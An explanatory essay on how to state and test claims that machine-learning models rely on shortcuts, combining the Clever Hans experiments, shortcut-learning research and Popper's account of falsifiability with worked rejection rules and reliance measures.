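# Testing claims that an AI system relies on shortcuts

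## What it means to say that a model uses a shortcut

In machine learning, a shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the usual data for a task but fails in cases where the solution the model's designers intended would still work. The examples a model learns from often contain several regularities that lead to the same answers, so a high score doesn't show which regularity the model has learned. Researchers ask this question about image classifiers, language models and game-playing programs, and many people answer confidently that a model does or doesn't use a shortcut.

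One such claim is that a model "answers questions about X-rays from the wording, not from the picture". Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Mirage* by removing the pictures. They gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 the questions from six standard benchmarks, three of them medical, without the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy. The group also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On questions held back from training, it outscored all the large models and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average.

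The text-only model's success proves that many of the questions can be answered from the text alone, but not that a model given the picture ignores it. Accuracy rose on average when the images were restored, so "these models never use the picture" is too strong. The 70 to 80 per cent also includes answers that random guessing among the options would have got right. The models may still rely mostly on the wording, but anyone who claims this should be able to name a result that would have shown it false.

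### The horse that seemed to count

The simplest case in which somebody did name such a result is more than a century old. In Berlin in 1904, a horse called Hans answered sums by tapping his hoof. He also answered strangers while his owner, Mr von Osten, was away, which made fraud unlikely. A commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for tricks, found none and recommended further study. Oskar Pfungst, who worked with the psychologist Carl Stumpf, then ran the experiments.

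In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst (1911) explains how to interpret the first test, in which nobody present knew the answer. If Hans answered correctly, he could think for himself and the inquiry was over. If he failed, he probably depended on some stimulus from the questioner or the surroundings, which the investigators would then have to find.

Pfungst showed the horse Hans cards with numerals on them. Hans tapped the correct number in 98 per cent of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in only 8 per cent of 49 trials when nobody could see the card. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right under this condition, and 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the sums. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so fatigue or a bad mood could not explain the difference.

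When Hans next wore large blinders, he was right in only 2 of the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner. In another 56 trials he could see the questioner despite the blinders, and he scored 89 per cent, so discomfort from the blinders did not cause his errors. Smaller blinders used earlier had given less clear results. In 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had peered over the edge, and he answered 72 per cent of those correctly. An observer who counted them as trials without sight would have concluded that Hans did not need to see, and Pfungst thought that some people had made this error.

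Pfungst eventually spotted the signal. After asking a question, the questioner bent forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. The questioners did not know they were doing this. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until 20, and Hans tapped 20. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but raised his head at 14, Hans tapped 14.

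Hans was not calculating. He started tapping when the questioner bent forward and stopped when the questioner's head jerked up. The experiments did not show how the horse's nervous system produced this response to a slight head movement.

### Some vocabulary

Nearly all the models in this debate are neural networks. A network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives, using multipliers called weights, and passes the results to the next layer. These intermediate results are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay the same after training.

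A network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. A formula called the loss function scores the error between the network's output on an example and the right answer, and an optimiser changes the weights to make the error smaller. This repeats many times over the training data. Nobody writes down the rule the network learns, so people can argue about what it is. Researchers measure performance on evaluation data, which they keep out of training.

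Most language models are transformers, networks whose layers contain attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) neurons. An attention head carries information from one position in the text to another, such as from an earlier word to the current one. MLP neurons are the units of a transformer's feed-forward layers, and each computes one number from the activations at a single position. A circuit is a subset of these components that a researcher claims carries out a given task.

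A decision rule pairs inputs with answers. A decision procedure is the steps a model takes to get from an input to an output. Two procedures can follow the same rule, as when one child adds on her fingers and another has memorized the table. A cue is a feature of the input that may influence the answer, such as the questioner's head movements for Hans. The intended solution is the decision rule that the task's designers wanted the model to learn. A heuristic is a simple rule that gives a right or nearly right answer for some of the inputs, and it is a shortcut only if the model uses it in place of the intended solution.

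### Stars and moons

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) made the idea precise with a toy task. Networks were trained to tell stars from moons in 4,000 pictures, half with a star and half with a moon. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter of the picture, and the moons were always in one of the other two. The moons were also smaller. At least three rules would therefore separate the stars from the moons, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels.

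Their taxonomy sorts decision rules by the data on which they work. Some rules, such as "star if there is any white pixel", fail even on the training pictures. Others overfit, which means they work only on the training pictures; an extreme example is a memorised list of all 4,000. A third group also passes the ordinary test, which uses new pictures from the same distribution. Some rules in this group still work on differently distributed data, such as pictures in which the experimenter has changed the positions or sizes of the shapes. Those that fail on such data are shortcuts.

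| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures, drawn the same way | Random positions | Random sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Memorised list of pictures | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| Location | holds | holds | fails | holds |
| Count of white pixels | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| Shape (intended) | holds | holds | holds | holds |

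The table also distinguishes shortcuts from memorisation. Testing on ordinary evaluation data immediately reveals a memorised list but cannot reveal a shortcut, because the cue the shortcut relies on is also present in those data.

Geirhos and colleagues ran the test with random positions on two networks that had both reached 100 per cent in training. A fully connected network, in which each unit of the first layer has a separate weight for every pixel, fell to 51.0 per cent. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, stayed at 100. The fully connected network's score rules out shape as its rule and is consistent with either location or blind guessing. Putting every star where the moons used to be would distinguish the two, because a location rule would get nearly everything wrong while guessing would still score half. Test inputs like these, on which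 the shortcut and the intended solution give different answers, make up a challenge set. The convolutional network's perfect score rules out location but not pixel counting, since the experimenters changed the positions and not the sizes.

For such cases, Geirhos and colleagues recommend not crediting a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain the result, a default they adapt from a maxim in animal psychology. By that standard, researchers should assume that the convolutional network counts pixels until a test with random sizes suggests otherwise. The maxim is a sensible guard against wishful thinking, but it is not evidence about which rule the network follows.

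Formal definitions of a shortcut do not all cover the same cases. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core part and a spurious part, and defines shortcut learning as reliance on the spurious part. The spurious part adds information about the answer beyond what the core part provides during training, but not during deployment. Location in the star-and-moon task would not count as spurious under this definition, because shape already determines the answer and location adds no information. The looser definition of Geirhos and colleagues covers both features that add information during training and features that are redundant, like location.

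### What counts as a shortcut depends on the task

A model that uses a shortcut should make errors on inputs where the cue and the intended solution give different answers. An ordinary mistake is not enough to show a shortcut, since a model that goes by shape may still misread a blurred star. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning in language models, describes an example from arithmetic. Lin and colleagues found that models often treated operations as if their order did not matter, even for operations where it does. The models did well on problems in a fixed format, but their performance collapsed when the experimenters shuffled the order of the premises.

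Social bias and shortcuts only partly overlap. Amazon developed a hiring tool that preferred men. Removing applicants' names did not fix this, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the names of women's colleges. Geirhos and colleagues treat this as shortcut learning, but add that only some algorithmic unfairness arises this way. If the designers had asked only for a copy of past recruiters' decisions, and those recruiters had preferred men, a model that preferred men would be unfair but would not be using a shortcut, because it would have learned the task it was given.

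Other rules are good enough for their purpose. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, because the phase of the moon drives both. A model that predicts the tide from the light might still do well enough for somebody who wants a rough forecast.

In all of these cases, whether a rule is a shortcut depends on what the designers wanted. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), another survey, illustrates this with photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so a model can classify them by the background. This is a shortcut if the task is to recognise the bird by its features, but it is the intended solution if the task is to classify by habitat. The survey also distinguishes the correlation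 in the data from the model's use of it. The correlation makes a shortcut possible, but there is a shortcut only if the model bases its decision on that correlation.

Researchers do not agree on what makes a correlation the wrong one to use. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers and sorted the reasons they gave, with some papers giving several. In 44 per cent the objection was that the correlation does not generalise to new data, in 36 per cent that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28 per cent that it does harm and in 18 per cent that a human would not use it. Only 4 per cent appealed to causation, the textbook criterion in statistics. One of these objections can apply to a correlation when another does not. Bell and Wang discuss a network that was supposed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but picked up on a metal token that technicians place on the patient. The token shows in the corner of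 the image, and its position differs slightly between hospitals. If the network is used only in the hospitals that supplied its training data, and they never change how they place the token, the objection about new data mostly no longer applies, but the token is still irrelevant to whether a patient has pneumonia.

A shortcut claim is therefore partly about the model and partly about the task, meaning what the designers intended the model to do and for which inputs. Two people could agree on every output and every activation of the bird classifier and still disagree about whether it uses a shortcut, because one wants it to sort birds and the other wants it to sort habitats. They can resolve that disagreement by stating the task, but not by experimenting on the model.

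### Dependence, rule and mechanism

Even once the task is settled, saying that a model uses a shortcut tends to combine several claims. The weakest is that the model's answer depends on the cue, so changing the cue while holding everything else relevant fixed changes the answer. A stronger claim is that the model follows a particular rule, which implies how it would answer on inputs nobody has tried. A further claim is that a particular internal mechanism carries out the rule.

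The blinders showed that Hans depended on sight. Stumpf remarks in his introduction to Pfungst's book that without Pfungst the group might have got no further than that. Finding the rule took more work, and the rule could more easily have been proved wrong. It implied that Hans would tap 20 when told to tap 13, and that he would overshoot by one if the jerk of the head came slightly late, and he did both. All of this was still compatible with more than one account of what went on in the horse's brain.

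The gap between rule and mechanism is just as wide in networks. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that two models may behave identically while one computes soundly and the other relies on brittle heuristics. "Identically" must here mean on the inputs tested, since a brittle heuristic fails on some input. Pan and colleagues report a finding about mechanism. Some questions require two facts in sequence, linked by an intermediate person or thing. By reading a model's activations, Yang and colleagues found an internal representation of that link when the model reasoned through both steps, but found none on questions that invited a shortcut.

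The claim about X-rays can also be divided into a claim about what the model depends on and a claim about the rule it follows. Asadi and colleagues removed the image and kept the wording, so they measured dependence on the image. To measure dependence on the wording, one would change the words and keep the image. One of their results also bears on the rule. GPT-5.1 did worse when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they asked the same question without mentioning the missing image. Whatever rule the model follows, it involves something besides the wording of the medical question. Asadi and colleagues take the difference as a hint of two underlying mechanisms, but their only evidence for this is the difference in scores.

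## Popper's account of empirical content

Before he tested Hans, Pfungst stated which result would end the inquiry in the horse's favour. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Karl Popper (1959) similarly argued that a theory belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it. The German original came out in 1934, when Popper was a young philosopher in Vienna. The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists there, held that a statement had meaning only if observation could in principle verify it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he rejected that test partly because it would make "unicorns exist" a scientific statement.

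### Basic statements and potential falsifiers

A basic statement reports that an observable event is happening at a particular place and time, for example "there is a white raven in this cage now". Other people must be able to check it. Popper prefers "this table is white" to "I see that this table is white" because anyone can examine the table. The class of basic statements contains every such report that somebody could make, true or false, including ones that contradict each other.

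"All ravens are black" contradicts every basic statement that reports a raven of some other colour. These statements are its potential falsifiers, and a theory is falsifiable if it has any. Popper defines the empirical content of a theory as the class of its potential falsifiers, so a theory that rules out more has more content.

Popper defines a theory's content by what it excludes because agreement is too easy to find. "All swans are white" implies that any swan in a given place is white, but not that there is a swan anywhere. A pond with no swans is therefore consistent with the theory. It is also consistent with "all swans are black", so anyone who counted such ponds as evidence could confirm both theories at once.

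Most predictions also need initial conditions, which are statements about the particular case. A law about orbits does not imply where Mars will be tonight without a statement of where Mars was before. A potential falsifier of such a law is therefore a statement that the initial conditions held and the predicted event did not happen.

A theory is falsifiable if some possible report would logically contradict it, so a true theory can be falsifiable. People falsify a theory when they accept a report that contradicts it. Popper thinks investigators should reject a theory only when they have found a reproducible effect that contradicts it and a hypothesis describing that effect has itself survived testing, so one stray report is not enough. His example is a family of white ravens in the New York zoo, which anyone who doubts the report can go and see.

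Even a simple report could be wrong. Calling something a glass of water implies a good deal about how it would behave, and no single observation can establish all of that. Popper compares accepting a basic statement to reaching a jury's verdict. The jury follows rules and answers a definite question, and others can reopen the case, but the verdict does not make the statement true. Investigators stop testing when they agree that a report is good enough for now, so every falsification is provisional.

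### Why "there is" and "all" behave differently

"There are white ravens" has no potential falsifiers. One white raven would verify it, but finding only black ravens in every forest in Europe would not contradict it, since a white one might live elsewhere or might not have hatched yet. The reverse holds for "all ravens are black". One white raven refutes it, but no number of black ravens can verify it, because it covers all places and times. This reversal occurs because denying a universal statement amounts to asserting an existential one, so "not all ravens are black" means the same as "there is a raven that is not black".

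Popper accordingly reads natural laws as prohibitions. The conservation of energy, for instance, becomes "there is no perpetual motion machine".

An existential statement becomes testable when it has enough detail. "There is a white raven in this cage" is easy to refute by searching the cage. Chemists had expected an element with atomic number 72 because of the periodic table, but by Popper's account every attempt to find it failed until Niels Bohr derived several of its properties from his theory of the atom. Chemists then knew what to look for, and they found the element, hafnium.

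Some statements mix the two forms. "After every toss that lands heads, a later toss will land tails" is unfalsifiable, but only because it sets no limit on the wait. However many heads come up in a row, tails could still follow. If the claim were instead that the very next toss lands tails, it would be falsifiable, because two heads in a row would refute it.

### More general and more precise

Popper's main method for comparing the empirical content of two theories is to ask whether one theory's potential falsifiers include all of the other's, plus others. If they do, the first theory has more content. Counting falsifiers would not show which theory has more content, because every falsifiable theory has infinitely many.

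Popper illustrates this with four conceivable laws about closed orbits. Each law covers either all heavenly bodies or only planets, and restricts their orbits either to circles or to ellipses. A circle counts as a special kind of ellipse. The table shows which observed orbits would refute each law.

| Observed orbit | All bodies: circles | Planets: circles | All bodies: ellipses | Planets: ellipses |
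|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planet on an ellipse that is not a circle | refutes | refutes | compatible | compatible |
| A planet on a path that is not an ellipse | refutes | refutes | refutes | refutes |
| A comet on an ellipse that is not a circle | refutes | compatible | compatible | compatible |
| A comet on a closed path that is not an ellipse | refutes | compatible | refutes | compatible |

The law that all heavenly bodies move in circles has the most content. Any orbit that would refute one of the other laws would refute this one too, and so would a comet moving in an ellipse, which the other laws allow. Extending a law from planets to all heavenly bodies makes it more universal, and narrowing the shape from an ellipse to a circle makes it more precise. Each change adds to the observations that would falsify the law without removing any.

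The method cannot rank "planets move in circles" against "all bodies move in ellipses". A planet on an elongated ellipse refutes only the first law, and a comet on an egg-shaped path refutes only the second. Each law has two refuting rows in the table, but that doesn't make the laws equal in content, because each row stands for infinitely many possible observations.

Popper's scale runs from tautologies at the bottom, such as "it is raining or it is not", which rule out nothing, to self-contradictions at the top, which conflict with every basic statement. A self-contradiction can't single out any observation to look for, so Popper requires theories to be consistent as well as falsifiable. A theory can also become logically stronger without gaining empirical content. Adding "somewhere there is a unicorn" to "all planets move in circles" makes the theory stronger, but it doesn't add any observation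 that would refute it.

### Counting the observations a theory can absorb

Popper's other measure of content is dimension, the number of observations that a theory can fit whatever they are. A theory with a lower dimension is easier to falsify. The equation of a circle, (x − a)² + (y − b)² = r², has three free numbers, two for the centre and one for the radius. An astronomer who believes that a planet moves in a circle can choose them to fit three observed positions. A fourth position will usually lie off that circle and refute the hypothesis. An ellipse has five free numbers, because one must also choose a second axis and a tilt, so by this measure it takes at least six positions to refute it.

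Dimension can rank theories that the first method cannot. No circle is a parabola, so the first method cannot compare them, but a parabola has four free numbers and a circle has three, which makes the parabola harder to refute. Popper thinks Kepler benefited from starting with circles, because observation clearly refuted them and he could move on to ellipses.

The idea resembles one from statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a rule fitted to examples will do on new ones. *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* (Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik, 2009) compares Popper's dimension with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures the flexibility of a set of classification rules. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the rules can classify correctly however the points are labeled. Suppose the rules are straight lines that separate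 plus signs from minus signs on a page. If three points form a triangle, then however the signs are assigned, some line separates them correctly. No set of four points allows this. For example, no line works for a square with plus signs at one pair of opposite corners and minus signs at the other. The VC dimension of straight lines is therefore three.

The dimension in Popper's sense is two, because a line can separate any two distinct points, but no line can separate the pluses from the minus when three points in a row are marked plus, minus, plus. Popper's dimension depends on the least favourable arrangement of the points, whereas the VC dimension depends on the most favourable one.

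This creates a difficulty for Popper's example. Corfield and colleagues point out that three positions in a straight line would refute the hypothesis of an elliptical orbit, since no ellipse passes through all three. By his definition, the hypothesis therefore has dimension two, or three if the observations are slightly imprecise, but not five. The same argument gives the same results for circles, so his definition does not rank circles against ellipses. His numbers, three for circles and five for ellipses, are counts of free parameters. The ranking still holds, because the first method establishes it without counting.

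Counting parameters can also mislead. Corfield and colleagues note that sine waves, which Popper treated as simple, have an infinite VC dimension even when frequency is their only adjustable parameter. This means that any number of points can be placed along a line so that, whatever signs they are assigned, some frequency fits them.

The two measures also serve different purposes. Learning theory assumes that examples arrive at random from a fixed source, and it uses the VC dimension to calculate how accurate a rule will probably be on further examples from that source. A scientist who follows Popper searches for examples that would refute a hypothesis. Corfield and colleagues consider the hypothesis that a flat plane separates women from men by weight, height and waist size. The investigator has already found a woman of 60 kg, 160 cm and 80 cm, and a man of 70 kg, 170 cm and 90 cm. A woman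 of 80 kg, 180 cm and 100 cm would refute the hypothesis, because the man's measurements lie exactly halfway between those of the two women. A random sample might never include such a woman, but an investigator can look for one deliberately. Seldin and Schölkopf (2013), in *On the relations and differences between Popper dimension, exclusion dimension and VC-dimension*, make the same contrast between active and passive learning. They find that Popper's concepts are more closely, though still distantly, related to concepts in the theory of active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to ask about.

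### Claims about chance

No run of tosses can contradict the claim that a coin lands heads half the time. A fair coin can land heads twenty times in a row, and over enough tosses it probably will. Popper admits that probability statements are, in strict logic, unfalsifiable, and that this seems fatal to his account, since physicists test and reject such statements all the time. He answers that they can do so only by deciding to treat very improbable results as if the hypothesis ruled them out.

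In practice the decision takes the form of a rejection rule. An experimenter might plan to toss a coin ten times and reject the claim that it is fair if at least nine tosses land the same way. Of the 1,024 possible sequences, 22 meet that condition, so the experimenter will wrongly reject a fair coin about 2 per cent of the time. If the rule requires the result to occur twice in a row, the chance of wrongly rejecting a fair coin falls to about 1 in 2,200, but the stricter rule will more often miss a biased coin.

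The experimenter must choose the rule before seeing the tosses. If the coin is fair, each sequence of ten tosses has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so any result is improbable under some description. Someone who sees the result first can always find a description that makes it seem damning, or one that makes it seem harmless. Fixing the rule in advance gives the claim about the coin potential falsifiers again, though these depend on the experimenter's decision as well as on logic.

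### Which assumption to blame

Refutation has the logical form *modus tollens*. If a theory T and auxiliary assumptions A together imply a prediction O, and O turns out false, then T and A are not both true. The auxiliary assumptions are any further assumptions needed to derive O, such as that the telescope works. The inference does not determine whether to give up T or A.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906, and concluded that an experiment can never condemn an isolated hypothesis. The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended it to all knowledge in 1951. He argued that we can keep any statement, whatever happens, by making large enough changes to our other beliefs. If they are right, no theory taken alone has potential falsifiers.

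Popper agrees that a failed prediction counts against the whole system of assumptions, and that investigators must often rely on instinct alone to decide which part to change. But he thinks they can often narrow down which assumptions are at fault by testing some of them separately. And if they have just added a new hypothesis to a system that has done well in many tests, and a prediction that depends on the addition fails, they have reason to suspect the addition. Pfungst tested one assumption separately when he ruled out discomfort from the blinders as the cause of Hans's errors. Quine could correctly reply that this check needed assumptions too, but a critic would then have to name one that is likely to be false.

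Anyone can save a theory from refutation by adding an excuse, redefining a term, calling the experimenter incompetent or promising that a cleverer theorist will remove the contradiction later. Popper concedes that logic forbids none of this, so whether a theory is empirical depends partly on how people treat it. As his main defence, he proposes that scientists accept a new auxiliary assumption only if it makes the system more falsifiable, and that they then treat the amended system as a new one and test it afresh. He makes an exception for small excuses about particular cases, such as blaming error for a single measurement that nobody can repeat.

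Astronomy has an example of a permissible rescue. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and calculated where that planet should be. The assumption added content because astronomers could look there and find nothing. In 1846 observers found Neptune there. Le Verrier later proposed a planet closer to the Sun to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. Popper's rule permits both assumptions, because it requires only that a rescue be testable.

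It can be hard to tell whether a rescue meets the rule. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for an effect of the Earth's motion on the speed of light and found none. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz proposed that bodies shrink slightly in the direction of their motion, just enough to hide the effect. Popper first cited their proposal as an assumption with no falsifiable consequences of its own. After the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out that this was a mistake, Popper admitted it in a later note and claimed only that the assumption is less testable than Einstein's special relativity.

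### Theories that outlive their anomalies

Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague in London, objected in 1970 that scientists do not behave as the account requires, and that they are often right not to. Le Verrier reported the irregularity in Mercury's orbit in 1859, but physicists kept using Newton's theory until Einstein's general relativity explained the irregularity in 1915. If they had dropped Newton's theory in 1859, they would have had nothing to replace it with.

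Lakatos proposed judging research programmes, each a series of theories that share a hard core of assumptions. Scientists protect the core by adjusting the auxiliary assumptions around it. A programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true, as with the prediction of Neptune. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain away failures.

Popper's account allows for part of this. He notes that a test usually decides between two rival hypotheses, and that a falsified one urgently needs a replacement. He also observes that scientists often work with statements they know to be false, because the results are accurate enough. A physicist in 1900 could therefore have regarded Newton's theory as refuted and kept using it. Most physicists did not regard it as refuted, though, because some auxiliary assumption might still have been at fault.

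Lakatos's criterion has its own weakness. He allowed that a degenerating programme may recover and set no time limit, so the criterion never requires a scientist to abandon one. His test of progress is otherwise close to Popper's rule about rescues, but it applies to a whole history of amendments and also requires some of the new predictions to succeed.

### Whether evidence can also support a theory

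Popper calls a theory corroborated if it has survived serious attempts to refute it. How well corroborated it is depends on how severe the tests were, not on how many observations agree with it. Popper remarks that although people have seen a great many black crows, "all crows are black" is less well corroborated than Robert Millikan's value for the charge of the electron. A palm reader's correct predictions provide little corroboration because they are too vague to be refuted.

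Popper insists that corroboration is not a probability. A theory cannot be more probable, on any evidence, than another theory it entails. For example, "all bodies move in circles" can never be more probable than "all planets move in ellipses", because a circle is a kind of ellipse, so the first claim is false whenever the second is. Popper argues that scientists want theories with high content, so they cannot be aiming at high probability, which is easiest to get by asserting very little.

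Bayesians, who measure belief in a theory by its probability and revise it with evidence, think this misses how evidence works. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a theory T after an observation E is P(T|E) = P(E|T) × P(T) / P(E). If T implies E, then P(E|T) is 1, and observing E multiplies the probability of T by 1/P(E). If T starts at 0.1, a successful prediction that people expected anyway, with P(E) = 0.9, raises it only to 0.11, while a surprising one, with P(E) = 0.2, raises it to 0.5. Risky predictions that succeed therefore support a theory most, as Popper wanted, and one can measure that support by the rise in probability, whatever its final level.

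Popper also holds that in a large enough universe the probability of any universal law is practically zero, whatever the evidence. If the probability starts at exactly zero, evidence can't raise it, because Bayesian updating multiplies the starting probability. Bayesians answer that it need not start at zero. They find it harder to say where it should start, which matters since two people who begin with different probabilities may disagree for a long time over the same evidence.

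Corfield and colleagues raise the serious objection that Popper cannot explain why people should rely on astronomers to predict the next eclipse. In his account, a theory's corroboration is only a report on its past tests. He advises choosing the theory that has best survived the severest tests, but this does not imply that its next prediction will come true.

The American philosopher Deborah Mayo has tried to supply what is missing without assigning probabilities to theories. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) and later work, she holds that data are good evidence for a claim if the claim has passed a severe test. The data must fit the claim, and the test must have been very likely to give a worse fit if the claim were false. Suppose a buyer who wants to know whether fewer than 5 per cent of a large batch of screws are defective inspects ten at random and finds no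 defects. If exactly 5 per cent were defective, this would still happen 60 per cent of the time, so the test was weak. Inspecting a hundred screws and finding no defects would be much stronger evidence, because a batch with 5 per cent defective would produce that result only 0.6 per cent of the time.

Mayo's definition gives a reason to trust a claim that has survived a severe test, because the test would probably have exposed the error if the claim were false. It also partly addresses Duhem's problem, since investigators can severely test each auxiliary assumption separately.

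The Bayesian Colin Howson objected that a claim can pass such a test and still be improbable. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a medical test detects every case but gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. A positive result would have been unlikely if the patient were healthy, yet only about 2 per cent of those who test positive have the disease. Mayo replies that the frequency of the disease does not measure how well anyone has tested a claim about one patient. A doctor deciding on treatment would still want to know that frequency. For many scientific theories, nobody has a comparable figure, so Mayo's approach has the advantage of not needing one.

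Judging how severe a test is requires a reliable estimate of how it would have turned out if the claim were false. The 0.6 per cent figure holds only if the buyer drew the screws at random. If the seller chose them, a hundred good screws are very weak evidence about the batch.

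## How to state a shortcut claim so that evidence could refute it

Suppose a company has trained a classifier that reads two sentences and answers "yes" if the second follows from the first and "no" if it doesn't. Given "The tall doctor paid the actor", it should answer "yes" to "The doctor paid the actor" and "no" to "The actor paid the doctor". A critic suspects that it only checks whether the words of the second sentence occur in the first, in which case it would answer "yes" both times. The critic could put this suspicion in at least four ways:

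1. The classifier uses some shortcut.
2. Word overlap influences its answers.
3. It answers "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence occurs in the first.
4. On pairs built like the two above, where every word of the second sentence occurs in the first, version 2 of the classifier answers "yes" at least 95 per cent of the time, and it does so even on the pairs that swap the two nouns.

No observation could refute the claim that "the classifier uses some shortcut." If the classifier gets every swapped pair right, the critic can suggest that it relies on sentence length instead, and if length turns out not to matter, the critic can always suggest another cue.

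The claim "Word overlap influences its answers" names a cue, and it would be false if the answers never changed with the overlap. But a shift of any size would make it true, and no finite test can distinguish a tiny shift from no shift. Changing the words also changes what a sentence means, so even a classifier that judged every sentence pair correctly would be influenced by overlap in this loose sense.

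A single "no" to a pair with full overlap refutes the strict rule "yes whenever every word occurs". But few networks follow a simple rule without exception, so a critic shown one "no" will probably reply that the rule was only meant to hold approximately. It is then unclear how many exceptions would refute it.

The 95 per cent version sets a definite limit on exceptions. Taken literally, it is weaker than the strict rule, which implies it, because it allows some exceptions and covers only one kind of sentence. The strict rule therefore has more empirical content by Popper's measure. But the strict rule is almost certainly false, and no definite result would refute the "more or less" version, so the 95 per cent version is probably the boldest one the critic could state and hope to keep.

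### A rejection rule for 100 pairs

Since the 95 per cent version is about a rate, it needs a rejection rule. The critic draws 100 swapped pairs at random from all those that a fixed list of nouns and verbs allows, and decides beforehand to give up the claim if the classifier answers "no" to ten or more. If the true rate of "yes" is exactly 95 per cent, the number X of "no" answers follows a binomial distribution, and

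P(X ≥ 10) = 1 − Σ C(100, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(100−k), summed over k = 0 to 9, ≈ 0.028.

The critic would therefore reject a true claim at most 2.8 per cent of the time. A false claim is more likely to pass the test the closer it is to being true. If the classifier really answers "yes" to only 80 per cent of swapped pairs, the claim passes about 0.2 per cent of the time, but if the true rate is 90 per cent, it passes 45 per cent of the time. With 1,000 pairs and a limit of 64 "no" answers, the chance of rejecting a true claim stays near 3 per cent, and the claim would pass less than once in 10,000 tests if the true rate were 90 per cent.

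These figures hold only for independent random draws. If the critic wrote ten pairs for each of ten verbs, one verb that the classifier treats oddly could produce ten "no" answers by itself. The list must also leave out verbs such as "met", because if the doctor met the actor, then the actor met the doctor, and "yes" would be the right answer.

The results could also match the claim because the classifier answers "yes" to everything. To rule this out, the critic needs pairs in which the right answer is still "no" but the second sentence contains one word that isn't in the first, such as "The tall doctor paid the actor" followed by "The actor paid the lawyer".

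### Measuring reliance

A model's reliance on a cue is the change in its answers when an experimenter changes the cue and holds everything else relevant fixed. For the classifier,

R = average over pairs of [ p(yes | full overlap) − p(yes | one word new) ],

where p(yes) is the probability that the classifier gives to "yes". If it gives 0.90 to "The actor paid the doctor" and 0.20 to "The actor paid the lawyer", its reliance on overlap for that pair is 0.70. The right answer is "no" in both cases, so a classifier that judged by meaning alone would score close to zero. One that always answered "yes" would score exactly zero.

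An edit usually changes more than the cue. The word "lawyer" might have an effect regardless of the overlap. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, address a similar problem in models that answer questions about images. To measure reliance on the surrounding scene, they erase an object from a photograph, leave the things that usually accompany it, and ask whether the object is there. Their measure is the error on that question minus the error on a question about an unrelated absent object in the same edited photograph. A model that always answers "yes" is wrong equally often on both questions, so it scores zero. They also tried placebo edits on two models, which changed the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

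Other researchers define reliance differently. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* averages a model's output over all values of the spurious feature, with the core information held fixed, and then takes the mean squared distance of the actual output from that average. If the spurious feature adds no information about the answer in deployment, this distance equals the error that the reliance adds there. It doesn't show which way the feature pushes the answer. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) adds one or two irrelevant numbers to each problem in a mathematics benchmark and divides the fall in accuracy by the original accuracy. It predicts that a model that genuinely reasons should stay robust. By this measure, a fall from 90 to 81 per cent equals a fall from 50 to 45, and a switch from one wrong answer to another doesn't count. Two researchers who both report "reliance"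 may therefore disagree about the same model without either having made a mistake.

### Partial and exclusive reliance

Even a large R does not show that the classifier uses only word overlap. If it did, no change that preserved the overlap would affect its answers, so a single such change that shifts them refutes the claim. For example, if the classifier answered "yes" to 97 per cent of the pairs in the original order and to 60 per cent of the swapped ones, its answers would depend partly on word order. The critic would have to drop "only", but could still say that the classifier relies partly on overlap.

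Real sentence classifiers rely on overlap in this partial way. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on a large set of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They had a language model write each suspected cue as a line of code, such as one that returns "true" when the sentences share more than two words. GPT-4o then rewrote pairs to make the code return "false" without changing the relation between the sentences. They counted a cue as used only if the rewriting lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant.

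Removing word overlap, defined in three ways, lowered the probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 points. These models can't be using overlap alone, because only 39 to 56 per cent of the pairs with such overlap were entailments, and the models classify more than 80 per cent of ordinary test pairs correctly. We also can't tell from the average how the reliance is spread, since a drop of 15 points could come from a small shift on every pair or a complete reversal on 15 pairs in 100.

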